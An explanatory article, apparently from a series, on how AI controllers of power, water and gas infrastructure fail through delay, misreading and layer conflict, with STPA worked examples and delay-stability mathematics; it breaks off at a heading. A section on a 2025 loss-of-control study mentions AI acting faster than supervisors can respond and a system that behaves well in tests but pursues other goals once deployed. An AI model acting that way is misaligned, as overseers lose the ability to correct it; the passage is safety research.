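# How AI controllers of critical infrastructure fail in real time: delay, misreading and conflict between control layers

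## How infrastructure is controlled in layers, and where AI has entered

Power grids, waterworks, gas plants and other critical infrastructure run largely on automatic control. An instrument measures a voltage, level or temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the value operators want, called the set point, and adjusts a valve, pump or generator to close the gap. For most of a century, these controllers followed fixed formulas that engineers tuned by hand. In the past few years, some operators have begun to give part of the work to AI controllers. An AI controller is a learned policy, or an agent built on a language model, whose output changes a physical process, either directly or by changing the set point of another controller.

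An AI controller can do damage even when every pump and sensor works. Its command may arrive too late, rest on a wrong estimate of the plant's condition, or conflict with a command from another controller in the same system. The likelihood of each failure depends on where the AI sits in the system, what it measures and what it is allowed to control. This section therefore describes ordinary control first.

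### The feedback loop

Take a town reservoir with a surface of 1,000 square metres. A pump fills it, the town drains it, and the operators want the water at 4 metres, which is the set point. The tank is the process. A gauge above the water is the sensor, the pump is the actuator, and the controller is a small computer that turns gauge readings into pump speeds. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the pump changes the level, the level changes the next reading, and the next reading changes the pump speed. The physics fits on one line:

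A dh/dt = I − D

Here h is the level, A the surface area, I the inflow and D the town's demand. If demand rises by 50 litres a second and the pump does not respond, the level falls by 18 centimetres an hour.

The gauge reading is not quite the level. Wind raises ripples, electronics drift, and the signal may be some seconds old when it arrives. Many controllers therefore work from a state estimate, the best reckoning of the true condition of the process, computed from measurements and a model. A simple estimator first predicts the level from the last estimate and the known flows, then moves part of the way towards the new reading:

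estimate = prediction + L × (reading − prediction)

With a prediction of 3.98 metres, a reading of 4.08 and L at 0.2, the estimate is 4.00. A small L smooths out ripples but makes a real leak take longer to detect. A large L does the opposite. Some quantities have no sensor. If nobody meters the town's demand, the estimator has to infer it from changes in the level.

### Layers and their time scales

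Even a reservoir has more than one control loop. The pump's motor drive holds the commanded speed within a fraction of a second. The level controller sends the drive a new speed every minute or so. A scheduler above both plans the next day's levels so that the pump runs mostly at night, when electricity is cheap. A float switch cuts the pump when the tank is about to overflow, whatever the other three have commanded.

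Each of these is a control layer, which is one level in a stack of controllers and has its own time scale, information and authority. The scheduler is a planning layer because it sends schedules, set points or limits to faster layers. The drive and the level controller are fast layers, which act on the process within milliseconds to minutes and stay within the bounds the planning layer sets. The float switch is protection, a simple independent device that disconnects equipment when a quantity crosses a limit.

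A power grid has the same layers of control. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a teaching text from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares grid frequency to the water level in a utility's storage tanks. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current makes each second, nominally 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. It drops when customers draw more power than generators supply.

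The comparison breaks down on speed. In the first seconds the grid's main "tank" is the energy in its spinning generators, and that tank is small:

df/dt = f0 × (G − D) / (2 H S)

G − D is generation minus demand, f0 is the nominal frequency, S is the combined rating of the generators, and H is the number of seconds that the energy stored in their rotation could supply full output. Suppose H is 5 seconds and a 60-hertz grid suddenly loses generation worth 2% of S. Frequency then falls at 0.12 hertz per second, or half a hertz in about four seconds, unless something responds. No control room can respond that quickly, so the first responses have to be local and automatic.

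*On an Information and Control Architecture for Future Electric Energy Systems* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) maps the control loops in a power grid. The fastest is protection, in which relays detect a fault and open circuit breakers in milliseconds. Two devices at each large generator act over seconds. The governor admits more steam or water when frequency drops, and the automatic voltage regulator adjusts the generator's magnetic field to hold its voltage. Operators call the governors' work primary control, and its response time is 15 to 30 seconds, according to EE Power's *Frequency Control in a Power System*.

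Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency below nominal. Automatic generation control, the secondary layer, brings it back. A central computer collects measurements from across its area and sends corrections to selected power plants. EE Power lists a response time of 200 seconds. The layer depends on fresh data, and NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1* treats a scan interval longer than six seconds as a violation. These figures are for ordinary disturbances; after a large upset, secondary control or operator action often takes tens of minutes, according to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012).

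Economic dispatch is slower still. This optimisation finds the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading a line, and grid operators typically rerun it every 5 to 15 minutes. The day before, they decide which plants will run (unit commitment), because a large steam plant needs hours to start. In the United States, regional operators do much of this through a daily auction (IEEE Potentials, 2017).

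Slower layers also take over from faster ones. Under UCTE's *Policy 1* (2009), a rulebook of the continental European grid operators, every party contributes to primary control within seconds. Secondary control replaces it over minutes, and rescheduled generation then replaces secondary control. Each replacement frees the faster layer's reserve for the next fault.

Water and chemical plants follow the same pattern, with different equipment and looser timing:

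| Layer | Power grid | Water or chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Relays and breakers, milliseconds | Trips and interlocks that stop a pump or shut a valve, milliseconds to seconds |
| Local control | Governors and voltage regulators, seconds | Loops that hold one flow, pressure or dose, seconds |
| Supervisory control | Automatic generation control, seconds to minutes | Software or operators that adjust set points, minutes to hours |
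| Dispatch | New generator outputs, every 5 to 15 minutes | Plant-wide optimisation, hours |
| Advance plans | Unit commitment, a day or more ahead | Production schedule or pumping plan, days |

Industry has its own numbering for these layers, the Purdue Model. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, and level 1 the local controllers. Level 2 holds the systems operators use to supervise one process, level 3 covers the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

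Engineers can design each layer separately because the layers run at different speeds. As Xie and colleagues explain, the designer of a slow layer assumes that the faster loops have already settled. The reservoir's level controller is designed as if the pump were already running at the commanded speed, and dispatch is designed as if frequency were constant. Nobody has to model the whole system at once, which is a large part of why grids could grow to the size of continents. This assumption becomes less reliable whenever somebody speeds up a slow layer.

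### Four kinds of controller

Most local loops use a PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It takes one input, the error e between set point and measurement, and moves one actuator:

u = Kp e + Ki ∫ e dt + Kd de/dt

Suppose the reservoir's controller has only the proportional term and adds half a cubic metre per second of inflow for each metre of error. An extra demand of 50 litres a second then leaves the level permanently 10 centimetres low, because the controller supplies the extra water only while that error remains. The integral term adds up past error until the gap closes, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. A PID loop has no forecast of the morning peak and no information about neighbouring loops, but it is worth keeping in the lowest control layer because it is cheap, quick and easy to inspect.

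Model predictive control (MPC) adds the forecast. It takes in many measurements and a mathematical model of the process, and searches for the series of future actions that gives the best result over some horizon. For the reservoir it might minimise

Σ [ price × pumping + w × (level − 4)² ]

over the next 24 hours, with the level always between 3 and 5 metres and w setting how much a departure from 4 metres matters. It carries out only the first action, reads the plant again and repeats the calculation. Smith (2025) sets out the usual cycle, in which MPC reads process data, calculates control actions and sends set points to the loops below, and notes that the algorithm has no built-in way to learn. When the pump wears, the model stays as it was until an engineer refits it. Building such a controller is slow too: Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, put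 it at seven to eight months, including tests that push the plant and record how it responds. They work for the automation company Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC and are making the case for the alternative.

That alternative is reinforcement learning (RL). An RL agent follows a policy, a rule that turns a state s into an action a. The state might be the water level, the hour, the electricity price and the weather, and the action might be a new set point. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward r, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected value of Σ γ^t r(t) as large as possible. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reservoir agent's reward could be the negative of the pumping bill, minus a penalty for a low level. Engineers can write a limit into MPC's calculation as a hard constraint, but basic RL has only the penalty, so they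 add hard limits around the agent.

RL learns by trial and error, which is risky in a working plant. The agent can practise in a simulator if there is one, but a membrane-filtration pilot at the water plant in Drayton Valley, a town in Alberta, had none. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a substitute from more than two years of logs, with 480 sensor channels recorded every second. They intended to use it to choose the settings of a learning algorithm, a more modest job than training a controller. Neural-network versions, fed their own predictions, tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps, or under two minutes of plant time. A method that stitched together the most similar recorded moments did much better, producing realistic membrane pressures over 30,000 steps, or about eight hours. The agent in that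 study only predicted sensor values and did not control any equipment.

A language-model agent takes in text, such as an operator's question, a list of alarms, a weather forecast or another program's output. It also produces text, including calls to software tools, which determine what it can change. It can advise with read-only tools, and it becomes an AI controller when it has a tool that writes set points. Its answers take seconds or longer, which is far too slow for the lowest control layers. The same input can also produce different answers, because developers usually build in some randomness, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that guidance with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly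 should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

### Where AI acts on a live process

The largest public example is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated RL agents there "directly and autonomously control" the removal of acid gas. A liquid solvent, amine, absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas, and steam then drives them out of the solvent so it can be reused. Too little amine or steam leaves the gas dirty, and too much wastes money. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, checked them, and introduced them in three phases. It reports that the plant uses 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needs far fewer manual interventions.

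The vendor reported those early results while a detailed evaluation was still under way. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025), a trade magazine report, repeats the announcement and adds no measurements.

The agents' layer has to be inferred from how the same algorithm, which also ran a distillation column for the Japanese company ENEOS, is usually installed. Donepudi and colleagues say it usually runs on a separate computer at "Level 2.5/3", between the supervision of one process and that of the whole site, and exchanges data with the plant's existing control system. If Fadhili follows that pattern, the agents sit above the local loops. The announcement does say that Yokogawa connected them to the existing control system to use the plant's safety functions, so protection stayed where it was.

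At Drayton Valley's water treatment plant, an agent run by RLCore sets the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so that filters can catch it. Two coauthors of the Drayton Valley study founded the company in 2024. According to RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, the agent adjusts the dosing set point on its own, within limits that operators manage. The company reports that chemical costs fell by 13% and that the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to one, a 92% reduction that it gives as 95%. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* also reports a 15% cut in the water used to clean the plant's filters.

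In June 2026 RLCore launched RLTune, a general product for dosing, pumping and aeration. In its launch statement, the company claims savings of 15 to 25% in chemicals and energy, more than the 13% from Drayton Valley. *From Research to Reality*, from Amii, the Alberta institute where both founders are fellows, reports that three water and wastewater plants use the company's technology.

Yokogawa trained its Fadhili agents in a simulator first, whereas RLTune starts from a year or two of a plant's records and keeps learning from the live process, so the limits around it matter a good deal. RLCore's *Safety Guardrails* lists a permitted range for each set point, a cap on how far it may move in one step, limits on process variables, alarms to operators and an off switch.

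In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLCore co-founder Martha White says the job is worth automating because people cannot sit at a terminal and "change a dosing rate every five minutes". That is a fair argument, but it also means that a layer that used to change settings a few times a day may now change them many times an hour. As an example of what the agent lacks, her co-founder Ganesh Rao cites the operator's knowledge that a big football game is on and that the load will rise.

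### Where AI advises

On public grids, by contrast, AI tools mostly calculate and recommend rather than control the grid. The grid is one subject of the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy (DOE) programme to speed up research with AI. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) put the first selection, in July, at nearly 300 projects. The department wants AI to improve the grid's planning, connection of new users, operations and security, with decisions up to 20 to 100 times faster, in DOE's words.

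Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, which supports research under the programme, is a set of language-model agents for control-room staff. One agent handles generation schedules, and another uses a hurricane forecast to look for equipment that might fail. Established solvers produce every figure, to guard against invented numbers. The developers tested it on standard grid models, with language models from 2025, and it sends no commands to a live grid. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a model for planning, the slowest layer. It is meant to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, to help planners fit new loads such as data centres onto the network.

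Other laboratories keep the same division of labour. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon's cloud company on tools that could help operators choose which lines to shut off during a wildfire, and one of the laboratory's researchers says the aim is to "augment human oversight" (PNNL, 2026). NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* predicts near-real-time decision support, still checked partly by detailed simulation and human review. Vendors also sell AI advisers, including the assistant described in Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*.

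Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes a more ambitious Genesis project, in which Microsoft and the department are partners in using AI to automate the control of nuclear reactors. The project is a development effort connected with the national laboratories and is still far from putting an AI controller in a commercial power station.

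None of these systems uses AI for protection. None uses a learned policy for automatic generation control or to replace a governor or voltage regulator on a public grid, and none lets a language-model agent write set points to a live process. The AI controllers at Fadhili and Drayton Valley work in the middle layer, choosing set points over minutes and hours as an operator or an MPC program used to do. But CISA and its partners note that some modern local controllers, at level 1, already run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state.

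The same agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop" because of safety and delay. The AI controllers at Fadhili and Drayton Valley already run without a human in the loop in the strict sense. Operators set the bounds and can take over, but do not approve each new set point before it reaches the plant.

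## What counts as a control failure when nothing is broken

Operators at Fadhili and Drayton Valley set bounds on what the AI controller may do. To choose good bounds, they need to know what can go wrong, including the many failures in which nothing breaks. Engineers have terms for these failures but do not always use them in the same way.

A fault is a defect or breakdown in a component, such as a seized pump, a cut cable or a bug in a program. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around it are bad enough. An accident is an event in which people lose something, such as lives, property or clean water. A failure mode is a distinct way in which control leads to a hazard, whether or not any component is broken.

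Take the town reservoir again, and suppose that the water below 3 metres is the reserve for fighting fires. A corroded float switch is a fault. A level of 2.8 metres is a hazard, and if the hydrants run dry during a fire that night, that is an accident. Letting the level sink because the latest reading is an hour old is a failure mode, and it needs no broken part. (Many engineers use "failure mode" more narrowly, for the way a component breaks, such as a valve that sticks open.)

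A hazard often passes without an accident, so a test that counts only accidents can miss it. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly round obstacles with at least 25 centimetres of clearance. In calm air it got past a single tree in all 20 test runs, but it also broke the clearance limit.

### Why checking every part is not enough

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can break and trace the consequences. Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For the reservoir to overflow, the level controller must fail to stop the pump and the float switch must fail too. If the controller fails this way once in ten years, and the switch fails once in every thousand times it is needed, the calculated rate is one overflow in 10,000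 years.

Both methods work well for worn bearings and corroded switches. But the multiplication is valid only if failures are random and independent. Leveson and Thomas point out that software and people do not fail at random. A flawed rule in a program gives the same wrong command every time its triggering conditions arise.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands had causes other than broken parts. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, reconstructs it from the Dutch Safety Board's report. Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed, from earlier tests, that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. The catalyst's composition had since changed, but nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene did react with the catalyst, and gas built up.

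The liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level, so an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly, had no display of how fast the temperature was climbing, and added heat. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

Until the vessels burst, the protection system and the relief valves worked as designed. A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) would list a valve that stays open when it should close, but not one that closes when it should and traps gas behind it, because that valve has not failed.

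Leveson and Thomas give a less harmful example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car does on a ferry. The ferry system came to a standstill until somebody found enough tow trucks.

### Safety as a control problem

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) proposed STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints, such as "the level stays above 3 metres". An accident means that the controls did not enforce a constraint. A broken part is one possible reason, and others include a bad design, a missing measurement or two conflicting controllers. Operators, managers and regulators also count as controllers, since they give commands and receive feedback.

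Each controller in STAMP has a process model, its internal picture of what it controls. The model includes the state estimate and assumptions about how the process responds to commands and what other controllers are doing. In a PID controller, assumptions about the process dynamics are implicit in the three tuning constants. In MPC, the process model is a set of equations that an engineer can read. Human operators have a mental model. An RL policy's process model is spread through the weights of a neural network, so nobody can read it directly.

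Many accidents come from a sensible decision based on a wrong process model. Thomas (2024) analyses a spacecraft crash this way, and the handbook identifies the craft as the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, and sensors on them registered a touchdown. The computer's process model then indicated that the craft had landed, when the correct action is to shut off the engines, so the computer shut them off 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the legs would produce false signals, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements.

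### STPA, worked through on a reservoir

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, turns the model into a four-step procedure. In an invented example, an AI controller sets a reservoir's pumping rate every half hour. The controller is an RL policy, rewarded for a low electricity bill and penalised when the water level leaves the 3 to 5 metre band. Each night a scheduler, the planning layer, sends it the next day's plan, which sets the permitted band and the hours when the pumps may run. A surplus or shortfall of 100 litres a second moves the level by 36 centimetres an hour.

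Analysts first agree on what they want to prevent. Here the losses are a town without water and flooded property. The hazards that could lead to them are a water level in the tank below 3 metres (H-1) and a level above 5 metres, where the tank overflows (H-2). Each hazard gives a safety constraint: the level must not fall below 3 metres or rise above 5 metres. "Pump failure" does not belong on the list of hazards because it is a cause, and naming causes this early tends to make analysts overlook others.

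Next they draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. Operators are at the top, followed by the scheduler, the AI controller, the pump drives and the water. The float switch is off to one side and can cut the pumps on its own. The drawing can already expose a gap. Here, no arrow runs from the float switch to the AI controller, so the controller would keep acting as if the pumps were running after the switch had stopped them.

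An **unsafe control action** is a command that creates a hazard by being given, withheld, mistimed or held for the wrong duration. Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete; too much or too little of a command counts as giving an unsafe one. Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances must be the actual conditions, such as "starts a pump when the tank is nearly full", rather than what the controller believes. Writing "starts a pump when it wrongly believes the tank is low" would mix in a cause.

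Finally, the analysts identify causal scenarios by working back from each unsafe action to what could cause it. They also ask how a correct command might fail to take effect. The table gives one cause for each type of unsafe action.

| Type | What the AI controller does | Possible cause | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Does not start a second pump as the level falls towards 3 m (H-1) | It takes heatwave demand for the usual lunchtime dip | Misreading |
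| Given | Starts a second pump when the tank is nearly full (H-2) | A lost radio link leaves an old reading in place | Misreading |
| Mistimed | Stops the pumps too late after demand drops (H-2) | Smoothing, waiting and pump response add up | Latency |
| Wrong duration | Stops pumping before the tank holds enough for the evening (H-1) | The plan relies on a full tank that nobody asked for | Layer conflict |

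In the heatwave case, the level is 3.6 metres at one o'clock. In all the policy's training records, the lunchtime dip ended within an hour. Today people are watering their gardens, and demand, which nobody meters, exceeds the inflow by 100 litres a second. The policy waits for the level to recover, but it keeps falling and passes 3 metres at 2:40.

The radio link drops out when the tank is at 4.6 metres and filling at 36 centimetres an hour. The receiver repeats the last good value, as designed. An hour later the true level is 4.96 metres, but the controller is still receiving 4.6. Electricity is cheap, so the controller starts the second pump.

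A stop command can take effect too late even when nothing is broken. Suppose a factory shuts down when the tank is at 4.7 metres, leaving a surplus of 100 litres a second that will make the tank overflow in 50 minutes. Smoothing of the gauge signal hides the change for 20 minutes, the next decision may be another 30 minutes away, and the command needs 5 more to take effect. The stop could therefore come after 55 minutes, 5 minutes too late. Delay can also make feedback loops unstable, but showing this takes more mathematics.

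The layer conflict starts with a plan that bans pumping from five to nine in the evening, when electricity is expensive. The town will draw 1,300 cubic metres from the tank in those hours. The scheduler assumed a level of 4.8 metres at five, which would leave a safe 3.5 at nine. But the plan specifies only the band and the hours, not the 4.8 metres, and the AI controller has been holding the tank at 4.0 metres, well inside the band, to save money. It stops the pumps at five, as the plan requires. Each layer's choice was reasonable given the information it had, but the level falls to 2.7 metres by nine.

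A cause can be classified by whether a quicker response, a more accurate picture of the system, or agreement between the control layers would have prevented the hazard. The lost radio link belongs under misreading, although the old reading resembles a delay, because a faster controller would only have made the same mistake sooner. Some accidents fit more than one category. At Moerdijk, the operators misread the chemistry, and their actions also conflicted with the protection system, because they were adding heat while it was shutting the gas in.

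The types and causes paired in the table can also combine in other ways. For instance, a misreading can make a command late. The float switch might well have stopped both overflows, but STPA still lists those actions because the method is based on the worst case, in which the switch also fails.

### Causes that do not fit

A controller can fail because its objective is wrong, which is a separate problem from delay, misreading or conflict between layers. Suppose the policy's penalty for an hour below 3 metres is €20, and waiting for cheaper electricity saves €50. The policy will then let the level fall below 3 metres even if its measurements are accurate, it acts on time and no other layer interferes. Better sensors would not correct this, because the error is in the reward.

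An attacker may feed the controller false levels, so sabotage can look like misreading from the controller's side. But an attacker can pick the worst moment and adapt to the defences. Leveson and Thomas handle this by also asking, for each scenario, whether somebody could cause it on purpose.

A pump can still seize after a correct command, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a sound way to prepare for such hardware failures. But hardware faults often trigger the other failure modes. If a gauge breaks and the controller keeps acting on its readings, the fault has led to a misreading.

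### Noise averages out and ignorance does not

Misreading has two sources that call for different remedies. Suppose ripples give each gauge reading a random error with a standard deviation σ of 4 centimetres. If the errors are independent, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so 16 readings bring it down to 1 centimetre. Now suppose that somebody also mounted the gauge 20 centimetres too low. With this constant offset b, the expected squared error of the average is

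σ²/n + b²

More readings shrink only the first term. After a million of them the average is very precise and still 20 centimetres wrong.

Statisticians call the ripples aleatory uncertainty, meaning randomness, and the offset epistemic uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge. Not knowing how a system behaves is also epistemic uncertainty. At Moerdijk, averaging over any number of past start-ups with the old catalyst would not have predicted how the new one reacted.

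The drone experiment shows both kinds of uncertainty in a learned controller. Senczyszyn and colleagues repeated the test in simulated wind, and the success rate was 95% at 4.5 metres a second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With only 20 runs, the 55% could easily be off by ten points, and more runs in the same wind would reduce that uncertainty. More runs in calm air would have kept giving 100% without revealing the effect of wind. The researchers concluded that the training had included too little disturbance, so they limited the drone to winds of up to 4.5 metres a second and added windy stages to the training. They have not yet reported whether the new training worked.

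Any controller can meet conditions its design does not account for, but this is a worse problem for a learned controller. An engineer can read the equations in an MPC program and notice that they leave out wind. A neural network has no such list of assumptions, and it produces an action for any input, usually without warning that the input is unlike its training data. Adding a second copy of the network does not help, because both copies have the same gap. Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* explains that this is true of software in general, because redundancy protects against parts wearing out and software does not wear out.

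### The December 2025 study of loss of control

Researchers have also applied STPA to AI itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) aims to make discussion of how people might lose control of AI more orderly. It takes the simplest arrangement, a human controller in charge of a process that contains an AI, and examines how the AI could cause trouble at each point in the control loop. The resulting scenarios can be read from effect to cause, for people who run such systems, or from cause to effect, for people who write the rules.

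Several of these scenarios would be familiar to waterworks operators. The AI may act faster than its supervisors can respond. Supervisors may overestimate what it can do, or fail to notice that conditions no longer match its training data. They may also leave it running when they know they should switch it off, because a service has come to depend on it. Other scenarios are specific to advanced AI, such as a system that behaves well in tests but pursues different goals once in use.

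Barrett and colleagues tried out their list on one invented case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to scan chats for bomb threats. They explicitly exclude automated AI controllers, management layers and interactions between systems, so the list does not cover the pumping policy as a controller. It still applies one level up, where the operators are the controller and the AI is part of what they control. The operators' process model then has to include the AI as well as the water. A full STPA of the reservoir needs both loops, but Barrett and colleagues supply prompts for only the upper one. They did not compare their framework with others, and they do not claim that it finds every path to a loss.

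### No probabilities, and a lot of judgement

STPA can't estimate how likely the tank is to fall below 3 metres, which a water company's board might reasonably ask. Its results also depend on who does the analysis. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to AI coding agents. They acknowledge that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly have drawn different control structures and found different hazards.

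The defenders reply that probability estimates are mostly illusory. Leveson argues that nobody can accurately predict the likelihood of an accident for a new, software-heavy design, because past data describe different systems. She would instead rate the strength of the controls against each hazard. She gives the example of a naval vessel whose owners relied on its official risk assessment and ignored an STPA. Within two months of entering service, it collided with a nuclear submarine in a way that resembled one of the STPA scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues similarly left out likelihoods because, without operating data, the figures would have given a false impression of precision.

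On judgement, Carlucci and colleagues reply that the method makes an analyst's choices visible, so others can check them. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to write scenarios, intended to help beginners and make gaps easier to find. This should reduce differences between analysts, but someone still has to decide where the system ends and which losses matter.

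The best evidence that STPA finds problems other methods miss is Leveson's account of a comparison at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team carried out a HAZOP, the process industry's standard study of deviations such as "no flow". It produced 436 actions but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team found the problem with less than half the people and half the time, without knowing about the fire.

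That is impressive, but the HAZOP had already missed the fire when the STPA team began, so STPA could only match or beat it on that point. Leveson herself says very few scientific comparisons exist. The reply on probabilities also works better as an argument against false precision than as an answer to the board's question. A rating of "strong controls" is a judgement too, and the board cannot learn from it whether to expect a shortage every ten years or every thousand.

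*All we can do is find problems* (Surfing Complexity, 2020) reports a talk in which Leveson said that hazard analysis by any method, including STPA, "cannot prove that no problems exist". A company deciding whether to let an AI controller run its pumps therefore also needs other evidence, such as a safety case or a measured failure rate.

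## Delay: when the right action comes too late

In the reservoir example, the AI controller correctly commanded the pumps to stop, but the command could take effect 5 minutes after the tank had begun to overflow. Missing a deadline like this is the simplest harm caused by delay. Delay can also make a controller keep correcting an error that is already gone, so that a small disturbance grows into a large oscillation. Both harms depend on latency, the time between a change in the process and the effect of the controller's response.

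### Where the time goes

Latency has six parts. Sensing is the time an instrument and its filters need to register a change. Transmission is the time the reading takes to reach the controller and the command takes to travel back. Queueing is the time spent waiting for the next scan, a busy computer or the next scheduled decision. The other three parts are computation, approval if a person has to agree, and actuation, which lasts until the process responds.

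| Part | Power grid | Water system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Milliseconds in a substation; up to 6 seconds between a control centre's scans | Seconds for a gauge; minutes if software smooths out ripples |
| Transmission | 3 ms for a trip signal; up to 500 ms for an operator's command | Seconds over a working radio link; hours or days if the link is down |
| Queueing | 60 ms to 1 s until a solar or wind farm's controller sends its next command | Up to an hour for a planner that runs hourly |
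| Computation | Milliseconds for a PID loop or small policy; 20 seconds or more for a large language model | The same |
| Approval | None for automatic loops; minutes for an operator | Minutes to hours |
| Actuation | About 40 ms for a switch; seconds to minutes for a generator | Minutes for a pump or gate, then minutes more while the water travels |

IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, limits how long the grid's messages may take. *Understanding and Validating Ethernet Networks for Mission-Critical Protection, Automation, and Control Applications* (Chelluri, Dolezilek and colleagues, 2014) gives the limits as 3 milliseconds for a trip signal, 20 or 100 milliseconds for automatic exchanges between devices, and 1 second for alarms. For protection, the worst case matters more than the average. A trip signal may very occasionally take longer than 3 milliseconds,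 but never more than 18. This is hard to verify because a ring of just ten network switches has 900 combinations of message route and broken part. Chelluri and colleagues found that 285 of them interrupt the route, and engineers need to know how long each interruption lasts.

Faster communication doesn't always help much. Power Systems Design reports a test in which engineers moved a circuit from one supply to another in 82 milliseconds. Opening the first switch took 38 milliseconds, the message between the switches took 3, and closing the second switch took 41.

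Water systems are slower and less regular. *Rigid-profile input scheduling under constrained dynamics with a water network application* (2020) models irrigation channels where water takes minutes to travel from one gate to the next. The simulation in *WaterAdmin* (2026), where language-model agents manage a town's network, advances in one-hour steps. *Why your SCADA System is losing data* (2026), an article by the vendor HMS Networks, describes outages lasting from hours to over a week as normal at remote pumping stations.

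Waiting for human approval can take longer than all the machine delays combined. During the blackout in Spain in April 2025, operators switched reactors (coils that lower the grid's voltage) too late.

### How delay makes a loop unstable

Let x be the distance of the reservoir's level from its set point. The controller corrects a fraction K of the error each minute, but its corrections respond to the error as it was τ minutes ago:

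dx/dt = −K x(t − τ)

In this example, K is 0.1 per minute, so the controller corrects 10% of the error each minute, and the delay is 20 minutes. At minute 0, a sudden draw lowers the level by 10 centimetres. The controller does not respond for 20 minutes because the new reading has not arrived. For the next 20 minutes it responds to the full 10-centimetre error and raises the level by 1 centimetre a minute. The level reaches its set point at minute 30 but keeps rising. It peaks 15 centimetres too high at minute 50, and by minute 88 it is 21 centimetres too low. Every command would have been right 20 minutes earlier. With a delay of 5 minutes, the same controller overshoots by less than half a centimetre.

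To find the limit between these two cases, try a solution of the form x = e^(st). Substituting it gives

s = −K e^(−sτ)

The error dies out if every s that solves this equation has a negative real part. Without delay the only solution is s = −K, so the loop is stable. As the delay grows, the solutions move continuously, and the loop can become unstable only when one of them reaches the imaginary axis. At that point s = iω, which describes an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks:

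iω = −K cos ωτ + i K sin ωτ

The real part requires cos ωτ = 0, and the imaginary part requires ω = K sin ωτ. The shortest delay that meets both conditions has ωτ = π/2 and ω = K. The loop is therefore stable only if

Kτ < π/2

With K at 0.1 per minute, control of the reservoir stays stable for delays up to about 15.7 minutes. At this limit the level oscillates every 63 minutes, four times the delay. The correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so it is strongest just as the level passes the set point, when no correction is needed.

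The level begins to overshoot well before the delay reaches 15.7 minutes. Overshoot starts once Kτ exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, which for this reservoir means a delay of 3.7 minutes. Operators who want a steady level should treat that delay as the limit.

Halving a controller's gain, K, doubles the longest delay it can tolerate. *Distributed Cooperative Control of BESSs in AC and DC Hybrid Microgrid* (2026) likewise recommends lower gains for longer delays in networks of batteries. The controller in *A Structured Optimal Controller for Irrigation Networks* (2022) sets each gate's gain at a quarter of the π/2 limit, a value its designers found partly by hand-tuning. This gives a Kτ of 0.39, very close to the value at which overshoot begins.

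Lowering K also weakens the response to real disturbances. An extra demand of 50 litres a second would leave the reservoir 3 centimetres low with K at 0.1 and 12 centimetres low with K at 0.025.

### The delay margin

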